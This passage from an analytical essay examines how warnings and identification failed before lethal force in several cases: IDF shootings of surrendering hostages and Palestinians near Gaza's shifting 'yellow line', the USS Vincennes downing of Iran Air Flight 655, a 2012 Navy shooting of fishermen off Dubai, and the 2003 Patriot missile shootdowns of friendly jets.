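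The same protocol prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting him to trust in a legal protection and then betraying that trust. The protocol gives pretending to surrender as an example. Israel has not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards both rules as customary law, which binds every state.

A fighter who fakes surrender breaks the law, but the next person who surrenders is still protected. The trick can still affect whether a reasonable soldier should have recognised a later surrender as real, and most of the legal argument in such cases is about how much. If past tricks were enough to justify shooting, nobody on the side that used them could surrender safely, including people who took no part in them. This would also put soldiers in more danger, because an enemy who expects to be killed if he surrenders has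 good reason to keep fighting.

The hostages were civilians taking no part in the fighting, so they were protected with or without a flag and did not depend on the law of surrender. The flag was only evidence of who they were.

### What the inquiry concluded, and what changed

A preliminary report found that the soldiers had broken the IDF's rules of engagement, according to OPB's *Israel’s military says hostages waved a white flag before being killed* (2023). In his final summary, Halevi said the shooting "should not have occurred" and the IDF could have prevented the deaths. But he found no malice, and said the soldiers had acted correctly as they understood the situation. Fabian reported that the IDF was not expected to dismiss or try anyone. Commanders were worried about appearing to restrict their troops during a war, according to The Jerusalem Post.

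The sniper said in his defence that local commanders had given him additional instructions to treat anyone who behaved suspiciously and came that close as a threat. If that is true, he followed the looser of two sets of rules. The patrol that killed Ali Salem Gaber in his parked lorry in Iraq had also been following local procedures that put the soldiers' own safety first. Punishing the sniper would not have changed the instructions given to other soldiers.

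Halevi reminded commanders that when there is no immediate threat and the person is not clearly an enemy, soldiers should take a moment to check before they fire, if they can. He did not announce any change to the rules themselves, but he ordered commanders to give troops photographs of the hostages and information about where they might be. He also wanted faster two-way communication between the intelligence staff searching for hostages and the brigades in the field. At a press briefing, IDF spokesman Daniel Hagari said that every soldier in Gaza had received the lessons (IDF (2023)).

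These measures deal well with the soldiers' ignorance about hostages. They would do much less to protect a Palestinian with a white flag, because no soldier would be carrying his photograph and his answer to a question in Hebrew might not help him.

The IDF may also never have learned of similar shootings. The soldiers decided to have the bodies identified only after noticing that Haim looked Western, and the IDF told Ynet that it does not usually investigate exceptional events during combat. The inquiry therefore describes one mistake in unusual detail but does not show how often soldiers made it. The Jerusalem Post called the shooting the second recent case in which Israelis had killed an Israeli who had a white flag, and suspected that there were others.

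### A boundary that moves

Under the ceasefire that took effect on 10 October 2025, Israeli troops held 53 per cent of Gaza, behind a "yellow line" that ran the length of the territory. Soldiers might treat a Palestinian's presence on the Israeli-held side as a sign of hostility, as in the "red" zone in Shuja'iyya. The line also moved, unlike the Gaza fence, along which Israel had long enforced a no-go strip, partly with remote-controlled guns.

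The defence minister, Israel Katz, ordered troops to mark the new line on the ground, according to Israeli media reports relayed by The New Arab. The troops put out yellow barrels and concrete blocks, with gaps between them. In January 2026 the Associated Press found that some stretches had no markers. The IDF's map and the White House's map differed, and neither matched the blocks. Chris Osiek, an analyst who located blocks from social media videos, found at least four urban areas where they stood several hundred metres deeper into Gaza than on the IDF's map. A military official said any deviation was no more than a few metres.

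Ahmed Abu Jahal's house in Gaza City was about 500 metres from the line on the IDF's map, but less than 100 metres from the markers. Someone who trusted the map could have kept walking at an ordinary pace for nearly five minutes after passing the markers before reaching where he expected the line to be.

The line also moved towards people who stayed where they were. In July 2026, residents and Hamas officials said that Israel had moved it forward in at least five places within days (Reuters, *Gazans uprooted as Israel expands ‘yellow line’ military zone*, 2026). One man told Gower (*Explained*, 2026) that the line had been about two kilometres away when his family arrived and was now within 240 metres. He said that Israeli forces had shot him twice. By October, the UN human rights office said that Israel controlled 70 per cent of Gaza (deHahn, *Gaza ethnic cleansing concerns rise with expanding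 Israeli occupation*, 2026).

### The warnings the military describes

The military official told the Associated Press that when someone crosses the line, troops give an audible warning and then fire warning shots. He said many civilians turn back at that point, although troops have killed some. Public statements describe the same sequence. In October 2025 the IDF said that suspects in northern Gaza had "refused to comply" after several attempts to drive them away (Dawn's *Israeli military admits opening fire in Gaza* (2025)).

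About a week into the ceasefire, troops fired warning shots at what the IDF called a "suspicious vehicle" and then fired on the vehicle itself. Gaza's civil defence service, which is part of the Hamas-run interior ministry, said at least nine people died, four of them children. A relative told Boxerman (2025) that the dead included his sister, her husband and at least three of their children. The IDF did not answer questions about the civilian deaths. As in Iraq, soldiers took a failure to respond as evidence of a threat.

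Some accounts mention no warning. One IDF statement, carried by Israel National News, described three incidents in which aircraft struck people who had crossed the line, but mentioned warning shots in only one. Zaher Shamia, aged 17, was filming himself and his friends playing near the line in December 2025 when shots were fired and the video stopped. A witness said soldiers approaching with an armoured bulldozer had shot him. The military official acknowledged that Shamia was a civilian and said the IDF was looking into the case.

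Even where troops follow the procedure, the signals are weak. The markers, which are the first warning, are missing in places. A warning shot stands out on a quiet road, but Gower's witness described gunfire all night, and people cannot pick out a warning shot in that noise. Fadel Naeem, a hospital director, almost crossed the line by mistake on a visit to Khan Younis and stopped only because locals shouted at him.

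### How many people troops have shot near the line

No two of the published counts cover quite the same thing.

| Who counted | Period | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDF, in Associated Press | To mid-January 2026 | 57 killed | People it acknowledged killing around the line, most of them militants by its account |
| Gaza Health Ministry, in Associated Press | To mid-January 2026 | At least 77 killed | Deaths from Israeli gunfire near the line |
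| UN human rights office, in a Reuters report by Farge | To 5 February 2026 | 152 killed | Verified killings near the line |
| UN data, in an appeal by the rights group ACRI | October 2025 to February 2026 | At least 224 shot | People shot near the line and to the west of it |
| Human rights partners of the UN's aid agencies, in Xinhua | To April 2026 | 196 killed | Verified deaths in attacks near areas where Israeli forces were deployed |

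*UN raises alarm over Israel's killings of Gazans near armistice line* (Farge, 2026) gives the UN office's total for all of Gaza as 453, almost the same as the ministry's 447 three weeks earlier, so the two disagree mainly about where and how people died. The ministry's figure for the line covers only gunfire, while the UN's may include shelling and airstrikes. The figure of 224 in ACRI's *Civilians Near or Crossing Gaza's Yellow Line Face Death* (2026) is higher than both figures for the line, probably because it includes the wounded and people further away.

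The dispute with the IDF is about who the dead were. Of the 152 dead counted by the UN, 50 were women or children, so even if every man was a militant, about a third of the dead were not men. Three weeks earlier, the IDF had acknowledged only slightly more than 50 deaths in all. By the ministry's count, 15 of the 77 had not crossed the line, and the procedure the military official described begins only when someone crosses it.

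The count of 196 in Xinhua's *UN aid workers warn against expansion of Israeli-controlled areas in Gaza* (2026) includes 18 women and 43 children. The UN's aid agencies said many of the victims were reportedly moving through areas without clear markings. Massoud (2026), in *Gaza ceasefire has not stopped Israeli 'genocidal acts', UN commission says*, repeated the number in October, so the count probably leaves out the summer. The UN office's newer total of 1,076 deaths, in WAFA's *UN documents killings of 1,076 Palestinians in Gaza since ceasefire last October* (2026), covers all of Gaza.

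### What the rules were, and for whom

Soon after the ceasefire began, Ynet's *IDF* reported strict rules that allowed troops to fire only to deter immediate threats or at armed militants who directly endangered them. But *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line* (Green Shaulov, 2026) quotes an officer on the line who said that until the spring of 2026 his battalion commander had briefed troops that any adult who crossed was subject to "shoot to kill". Several officers, including him, said that the divisional commander, Brigadier General Liron Batito, had recently replaced this with a procedure for arresting suspects, under which troops could at most shoot at the knees. Batito was responding to criticism after troops shot a man on crutches and killed two aid lorry drivers.

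The IDF denied that the rules had changed and called this a clarification of procedures. Both accounts could be true if the written rules always required a threat but battalion commanders taught that crossing the line was one. Batito could then have changed what soldiers did without changing the text. The sniper in Shuja'iyya had described the same gap between the general rules and his local instructions.

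Some officers objected to the softer procedure, arguing that Hamas sends civilians across to test how troops respond and would see restraint as weakness. Militants had killed four soldiers between the ceasefire and late May, so the danger was real. That low number could mean that the threat was small or that the harsh rules were deterring attacks. But the same officers acknowledged that Palestinians approached or crossed the line every day and that not all of them were hostile, so troops following a rule to shoot every adult who crossed were certain to kill harmless people.

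The UN human rights office objects to the principle behind the shootings as well as to the number of casualties. In January 2026 it said that targeting civilians solely for being close to the troops' positions would be a war crime (ReliefWeb). In July, ACRI asked the defence minister to repeal any order that permitted live fire just because someone had crossed or approached the line. It wants soldiers to establish in each case that the person poses an immediate and concrete threat. The IDF told Gower that its soldiers do not "knowingly fire at civilians" who are not a threat. This does not answer the UN's main concern, because a soldier who has learned to see every crossing as a threat can kill a civilian without realising that the person was harmless.

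The most recent detailed account of the rules comes from officers interviewed in August 2026 for Ynet's *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'*. The officers said troops who saw armed men on the Hamas side of the line now needed permission to strike, in some cases from the chief of staff. But if a battalion commander saw a threat to his own forces, "he fires without asking". *IDF troops fire on Hamas sniper near Gaza ceasefire line* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF announced its first strike under the new limits on 11 August, against a suspected sniper near the line.

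The August limits mostly protect people whom Israeli forces would otherwise have targeted deep inside Gaza. The safety of a farmer or child who wanders up to the blocks still depends on what the nearest soldier considers a threat. It is unknown whether Batito's instruction has made soldiers slower to fire, because no count of deaths near the line extends past April. The only later figure comes from the United Nations' *Israeli attacks on Gaza intensify amid surge of West Bank settler violence*, which reports 57 killings from 13 to 20 July, 34 of them far from the line. If the other 23 people died near it, that is about three a day, more than twice the average up to February. But Israel was also stepping up its strikes and pushing the line forward that month, so the week is a poor test of the arrest procedure.

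## The Persian Gulf, 1988 and 2012: Iran Air Flight 655 and a fishing boat off Dubai

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter, warned it by radio and treated its silence as a sign of attack. Unlike a spotlight at a checkpoint, a radio warning reaches only someone with a receiver tuned to the right frequency. More than half of the warnings to Flight 655 went out on a frequency it could not receive.

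Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, reported in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Aegis, the ship's combat system, had recorded the radar data and every button its main operators pressed, so Fogarty could compare the data with what the sailors remembered. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, also investigated. The Islamic Republic of Iran's *Memorial* (1990), its written case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, objects that ICAO took much of its material from the American report and could not check it.

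### Seven minutes over the strait

US warships had been escorting tankers through the Gulf since 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked a US warship, USS Stark, and commanders then told captains they did not have to wait to be fired on before shooting. On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from the cruiser USS Vincennes. Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, closed in on the boats and opened fire at 06:43 UTC.

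Flight 655 took off four minutes later from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. It was 27 minutes late for a short, regular trip to Dubai. The task force had instructions to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had that label before anyone assessed it.

At 06:50 a sailor reported that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. About the same time one of the Vincennes's guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and equipment around the combat information centre. A minute later the crew told the task force commander that they would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, but told them to warn it first.

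Captain Will Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The first missile hit the airliner 38 seconds later, eight miles from the ship. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and had been focused on the gunboats for much of that time.

### Which warnings the pilots could receive

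Ships in the Gulf used two emergency frequencies, 243 MHz for military aircraft and 121.5 MHz for civil ones. After the attack on the Stark, the United States issued a notice to airmen, a safety bulletin for pilots, asking aircraft in the region to listen on either frequency. Flight 655 had no equipment for 243 MHz, according to the ICAO findings reported by UPI (1988). Fogarty's timeline contains nine challenges.

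| Time (UTC) | Frequency | How the caller addressed the aircraft | Could the pilots have received and recognised it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:49 | 243 MHz | "Unidentified Iranian aircraft", with course, speed and altitude | No |
| 06:50 | 121.5 MHz | "Unknown aircraft", with course, speed, latitude and longitude | If listening, by checking their position |
| 06:51 | 243 MHz | "Iranian fighter" | No |
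| 06:51 | 121.5 MHz | "Unidentified aircraft", with course, speed and altitude | If listening, by comparing the figures |
| 06:52 | 243 MHz | As an Iranian fighter | No |
| 06:52 | 121.5 MHz | "Unknown aircraft", with course, speed and altitude | If listening, by comparing the figures |
| 06:52 | 243 MHz | "Iranian F-14" | No |
| 06:53 | 121.5 MHz, from USS Sides | By its transponder code and its bearing from the Vincennes | If listening, at once |
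| 06:54 | 243 MHz | By course and speed, with talk of the missile in the background | No |

ICAO and Fogarty both counted four challenges on 121.5 MHz, but ICAO counted seven on 243 MHz and Fogarty five. Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988* lists three on 121.5 MHz, perhaps because it omits the one from USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away. By any of these counts, at most four challenges could have reached the cockpit.

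Only one request was coded for the airliner, according to ICAO findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. That was almost certainly the call from the Sides, since a pilot knows his own transponder code. Judging by the airliner's distance and speed, the call went out 25 to 40 seconds before Rogers turned the key. As with the last signals in Baghdad, even a recipient who understood it had very little time to obey.

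The other three calls on 121.5 gave the plane's speed over the ground, as measured by radar, which a crew in the middle of a climb would have had to convert to compare with their own instruments. An airspeed indicator reads low in thin air, so at 10,000 feet in still air, pilots covering 360 knots over the ground would see about 310 on the dial. They could easily have concluded that the ship was talking to someone else. The misidentification also affected the wording of the warnings. An airline pilot who somehow heard the order to the "Iranian F-14" would have had good reason to ignore it.

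Fogarty thought the captain, Mohsen Rezaian, was probably too busy climbing and talking to two sets of controllers to listen to 121.5. Two senior Iran Air pilots gave the same explanation in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Officials Cite Possible Radio Lapse*. But ICAO found that the crew knew of a company instruction to monitor the frequency at all times. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the failure to listen and respond "significantly negligent". Fogarty never obtained the flight recorders, which might have shown whether the crew heard anything.

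### What the silence was worth

The briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf had told crews that neither Iranians nor airliners would answer on 243 MHz, so silence on that frequency did not help distinguish a fighter from an airliner. If anything, silence suggested an airliner, because an Iranian military patrol plane had replied when the Vincennes challenged it on both frequencies at 06:48, and had promised to stay clear.

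Like repeated signals at a checkpoint, the four calls on 121.5 MHz were not independent, because a crew that had not tuned in would miss them all. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all airliner crews were not listening at that stage of a flight. Then even if every attacker stayed silent, getting no answer would only double the odds of an attack, however many times the ship called.

The Navy also had little experience of how airliners responded to challenges. In the month before the shooting, its ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. When a British Airways flight obeyed a ship's challenge near Dubai on 8 June, its turn immediately brought it close to another civil aircraft, and the American embassy apologised.

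Standing orders told captains to use more than one kind of warning. If radio failed, they could lock on with fire-control radar, shoot flares, flash searchlights or fire warning shots. Airliners normally have no equipment to detect a radar lock, so the pilots would not have noticed that warning either. They would probably also have missed flares or searchlights at ten miles or more, since visibility was eight to ten miles.

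The same orders let a captain move on to self-defence "if you are confident that the warning has been received". Nobody on the Vincennes could be confident of that because, as Fogarty wrote, a ship cannot know whether an aircraft has heard a challenge unless the aircraft answers or turns away. He still found that Rogers had followed the rules of engagement, which allowed a captain to fire if he judged an attack imminent. In practice, the requirement to be confident of reception did not protect the airliner.

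### How an airliner acquired a fighter's code

The Vincennes could also question an aircraft electronically, using identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship sends a coded pulse, and the aircraft's transponder replies automatically. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missile hit.

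The sailor who reported the F-14 had seen a different reply on his indicator, Mode II code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty reconstructed the mistake in four steps.

1. The sailor selected the airliner's track on his display as it left Bandar Abbas.
2. This set a "range gate", the area from which his indicator would show replies, over the airport.
3. The symbol for the airliner then moved with the plane, but the gate stayed where it was unless he moved it by hand. He left it for almost 90 seconds, during which the plane would have flown about seven miles.
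4. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas probably answered the ship's question. Its signal could travel unusually far that day because a layer of air over the sea was trapping radio waves.

The indicator had shown a real reply, but the sailor attributed it to the wrong aircraft. An Iranian C-130 transport sending Mode I code 11 may have added to the confusion, but it took off too late to explain the first report.

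The petty officer who coordinated the air picture interrogated the airliner's transponder again and got only a Mode III reply. That should have cast doubt on the identification of the aircraft as an F-14, but he and others had already accepted it, and an F-14 could also send Mode III.

### Correct data, wrong reports

Aegis never linked the military code to the airliner, and its other readings were accurate as well.

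| | What the ship's system recorded | What members of the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit | Descending over the last 15 miles or so, with several recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 380 to 385 knots in the last minute | About 450 knots |
| Transponder | Civil code 6760 only | Military code 1100, and a civil code of 6675 |
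| Path | Within the 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from its centre | Off the airway and veering into an attack |

The altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until the plane was about 15 miles away. Then the petty officer began calling out that it was descending, although his display showed a steady climb. He repeated his reports in every gap on the internal circuit, in case the officers forgot the aircraft while fighting the boats, and by the end he was shouting.

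A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone who is sure what is happening may unconsciously alter or reject information that does not fit. The petty officer was convinced he was watching an F-14 on its way to attack, and an attacking plane would be expected to dive.

Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had confused altitude with range or had called out only the range. A sailor who hears "eleven, ten, nine" as a plane approaches could take the numbers for thousands of feet. Some of the evidence also came from faulty memory. The figure of 7,800 feet was the altitude of the wreckage falling into the sea 33 seconds after the missile hit.

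These explanations are compatible, and recordings can't establish how much each contributed, because the ship's list of recorded circuits does not include the internal circuit. The best evidence for the effect of expectation comes from the Sides. Its sailors also saw a climbing aircraft with a civil code, two of them recognised it as the regular Iran Air flight, and their captain decided it was no threat. His decision was easier, though, because he was not fighting gunboats and the plane was not coming straight at him.

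On the Vincennes, one officer jumped up and called out "possible" commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. But the captain's chief adviser on air defence accepted the reports of a descent without looking at his own console, which showed the aircraft climbing. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

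The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe argued that no single error was critical, since an attacker could imitate an airliner's code and could still attack from 13,000 feet. The civil code, steady climb and position inside an airway were each weak evidence, but together they fit an airliner much better than a fighter beginning its attack, and Rogers never got to weigh them together.

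Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. A program using that data would not have mistakenly concluded that the plane was descending or assigned it the wrong identification code. It would still have needed rules for an "assumed enemy" that kept approaching and did not answer, and using the Navy's existing rules would have built the weakest inference into the program.

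### What the Navy proposed to change

Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. His other proposals dealt with warnings, displays and air routes.

| Problem | Proposed remedy | Response in August 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots could not tell whom a ship was calling | Quote the transponder code and a position relative to a landmark | Crist rejected this wording, saying that the task force's own revised warning was adequate |
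| The large screens did not show altitude | Add it as an option | Crowe agreed and suggested showing "ascending" or "descending" as well |
| The IFF range gate did not follow the selected aircraft | Find a way to link the two | Crist and Crowe approved |
| Ships had one civil radio, and changing its preset frequency could take an hour | Keep working with air traffic controllers on communications | Crist and Crowe approved |
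| Airliners crossed the Gulf at altitudes that attackers might use | Have ICAO revise the routes and issue a notice telling flights to reach 25,000 feet over land | Crist and Crowe approved |
| The task force labelled all aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" | Correct the instruction | Crist said he would order this |

Linking the range gate to the selected aircraft was the most precise remedy because it would remove the cause of the original misidentification. An arrow showing a climb would also have helped, but the adviser who never looked at his console might have missed it.

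The 25,000-foot notice suited long-distance jets much better than Flight 655. At its average rate of climb, the plane would have needed about 14 minutes to get that high, and the 123-mile route would have taken only about 19 minutes at its final speed. Bandar Abbas is on the coast, so the pilots would have had to circle over land to reach that height before setting out.

Crowe passed the recommendations to the head of the Navy for action. In March 1989 the ICAO Council endorsed its air navigation commission's safety conclusions and urged states to coordinate civil and military flying, according to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992).

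### Who was to blame

In the first official American account, a statement preserved by the Reagan Library (1988), President Reagan called the shooting a "proper defensive action" and said the plane had ignored repeated warnings. Fogarty's inquiry disproved the Navy's early claims about the descent and the military code, but still found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent.

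The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the Pentagon faulted one officer for not checking what he told the captain. Crist was harsher on this officer and issued him an administrative censure, but a memorandum released by the U.S. Department of Defense shows that Carlucci had it withdrawn.

Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the fight with the gunboats and letting an airliner fly into it. The control tower had previously warned airlines of fighting but did not warn this flight. However, the American ships had opened fire only four minutes before take-off, which left little time for word to reach the tower. A warning to the pilots also would not have corrected the sailors' mistakes.

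Iran's legal case is stronger on the ship's location. Iran argues that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters, and Fogarty's report confirms that it did so during the gunfight. At least two of the radio challenges nevertheless described the ship as operating in international waters.

Iran also argues that the ship had the civil flight schedule on board and should have been expecting Flight 655. A sailor checked the schedule but missed the flight, partly because of the dim light, a time-zone difference and the plane's late departure, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. Iran's criticism is fair, because a schedule that a sailor has to search in dim light is a poor safeguard for an airliner with 290 people aboard.

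Iran's claim that the warships never misidentified the airliner is much less convincing. The crew of the Vincennes told their commander before firing that the target was an F-14, and afterwards reported that they had shot one down. The ICAO Council deplored the use of weapons against a civil aircraft and attributed the loss to "errors in identification", but did not grant Iran's request to condemn the United States.

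### The fishing boat and the supply ship

On 16 July 2012 a security team on USNS Rappahannock, a Navy supply ship, fired a heavy machine gun at a small fishing boat near Jebel Ali, a port in Dubai, killing one Indian fisherman and wounding three others. The Navy had good reason to fear small boats. One packed with explosives had killed 17 sailors on USS Cole in Yemen in 2000, and an exploding dhow had killed three more Americans in the Gulf in 2004 (Butler Eagle, *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly shooting*, 2013).

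The Navy said the team had used "non-lethal, preplanned responses" and had repeatedly tried to warn the boat away (US Naval Forces Central Command's *USNS Rappahannock Fires after Vessel ignores warnings* (2012)). The next day, gCaptain's *U.S. Navy to Deal With Fishermen Shooting Fallout* (2012) listed spoken warnings, radio calls and warning shots. Survivors told reporters they had received no warning.

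The Navy published the result of its inquiry in April 2013. The encounter lasted less than two minutes, and the team tried twice to warn the boat, according to The National's *US Navy sailors used appropriate force in shooting off Dubai*. The first announcement had suggested more warnings. A small boat can turn within seconds, so the fishermen had time to obey any warning they noticed and understood. It is therefore more likely that they missed or misread the warnings than that they tried to comply too late.

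The fishermen and the Navy could both be telling the truth. A radio call does not reach a crew with no radio on that channel, and men standing beside an outboard engine may not hear a shout. To clear the team under the standing rules of engagement, investigators had to decide only whether the sailors had reasonably seen hostile intent, not whether the warnings had reached the crew. They found that the boat's fast approach was enough (Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting*). The United States compensated the dead man's family. The United Arab Emirates did not help the investigators. Dubai's police chief had said that the boat was on its proper course and posed no danger.

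The boat's apparent collision course was treated as part of the evidence that it was a threat, as the airliner's course had been in 1988. But a collision course depends on the movement of both vessels. The Vincennes had manoeuvred to within a mile of the centre of the airway, so any airliner flying to Dubai that morning would have seemed to be heading almost straight for it. If the police chief was right, the fishermen were also following their intended route, and a large ship was in their path.

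## Air defence, 2003 to 2026: machine identification and friendly aircraft shot down

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three aircrew. The soldiers trusted their computer, which reported incoming missiles where there were none. The sailors who shot down Iran Air Flight 655, by contrast, had misread or misreported accurate information from their computer. A Patriot battery challenges a jet with a coded radio signal instead of a shout or a light, and equipment on the aircraft should answer without the pilot doing anything.

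### A challenge that only friends can answer

With identification friend or foe (IFF), which the Vincennes also used, a battery marks an aircraft as friendly if its transponder sends back the right code. IFF has five modes, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. The two that mattered in 2003 were Modes 1 and 4. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, which is unencrypted. Mode 4 is encrypted, so an enemy cannot easily fake the reply.

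Despite its name, IFF cannot identify a foe. A correct reply is strong evidence of a friend, but silence shows only that no friend has answered. An enemy missile never answers, and a friendly aircraft may also fail to, for several innocent reasons:

- The transponder has broken or lost power, perhaps without any warning in the cockpit.
- The codes do not match, because the aircraft has an old one or nobody has given the battery the new one.
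- The crew switched the transponder off over enemy territory, where its replies could give them away, and forgot to switch it on again.
- The aircraft is banking, and its wing or body blocks the signal.

When something in the air doesn't answer an identification signal, how strongly that silence suggests a missile depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in Iraq. It counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. The table shows how strongly silence would suggest a missile if friendly aircraft failed to answer at different rates and missiles never answered.

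| Friendly flights that fail to answer | Number of silent friendly flights | Chance that something silent is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,050 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 410 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 69% |

The board's public summary gives no failure rate for Mode 4, but states that it "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Even if Mode 4 failed only 1 per cent of the time, a battery that fired at everything that did not reply would shoot at about 45 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. A Patriot therefore also has to identify objects by how they move.

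### What automatic mode leaves to the crew

The Patriot's radar follows an object, and its computer compares the object's speed, height and path with stored criteria for each kind of target. The crew then see a symbol for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. They are supposed to combine this with information from other sources to decide whether the object is hostile.

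In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none" arrangement because it gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system for more than 35 years when he wrote the paper.

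The logic of the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots cover much lower and busier airspace, where objects are easier to confuse. Early studies, including Hawley's, found the computer's rules too "brittle" for this, meaning they failed in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

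That changed in 1991, when the Army used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Afterwards the Army came to trust the system, and reduced the training and experience of its crews. There had been reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

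At 2.48 in the morning, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait, and killed the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun to descend and was at about 17,900 feet. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They challenged it by IFF, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

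The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board found no firm evidence that the IFF had responded to any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, and the investigators found that some power failures might not show in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for returning without a working IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew about the fault.

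The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers had to reach their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, and they had no Mode 1 codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though having them might have made no difference. If the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, it would not have answered in Mode 1 either.

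The computer's criteria also contributed. The Army had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were broad enough to include a jet descending towards its own airfield. The board thought the Army should have based them on what Iraq was known to have. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre as saying that operational tests had already shown that a Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. According to Scharre, the Army had not corrected the fault or included it in training.

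The crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, says the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after it was misclassified, including the missile's flight time. The British board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. A delay would have tested the classification without the airmen having to do anything. But the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

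The American inquiry found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement and without negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among the causes. The British conclusion is more useful for preventing another shootdown, because another crew that obeyed the same rules could make the same mistake.

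The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF test with a control authority after every take-off. The test matters more because it also catches faults that nobody has thought of.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last email home. On 2 April he was flying one of two F/A-18s back from a bombing mission over Baghdad. According to CNA, an E-3 early-warning aircraft tracked both jets and reported them as friendly. A Patriot battalion near Karbala, which had moved forward to protect troops from threatened chemical attacks, also tracked the jets but labelled them unknown. Its system never matched its tracks to the E-3's. The system then classified White's jet, which was in the lead, as a ballistic missile that would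 land inside the area the battalion was defending.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone made it ready, which was supposed to allow a second look. When the missile track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Within seconds, a launcher fired the missile that killed White.

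The new safeguard had combined getting ready to shoot with deciding to shoot, two steps that a guard needs to keep separate. A soldier at a checkpoint can raise his rifle and still decide not to shoot. CNA adds that the operator had not examined the track before giving the order and had not been monitoring the available information that identified the jets as friendly.

The accounts differ on whether anyone ordered the launch. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing US Central Command's summary, reports that a command centre ordered two missiles fired, whereas CNA and Hawley describe an automatic launch. The summary may be referring to the order to make the launchers ready, which had the effect of an order to fire.

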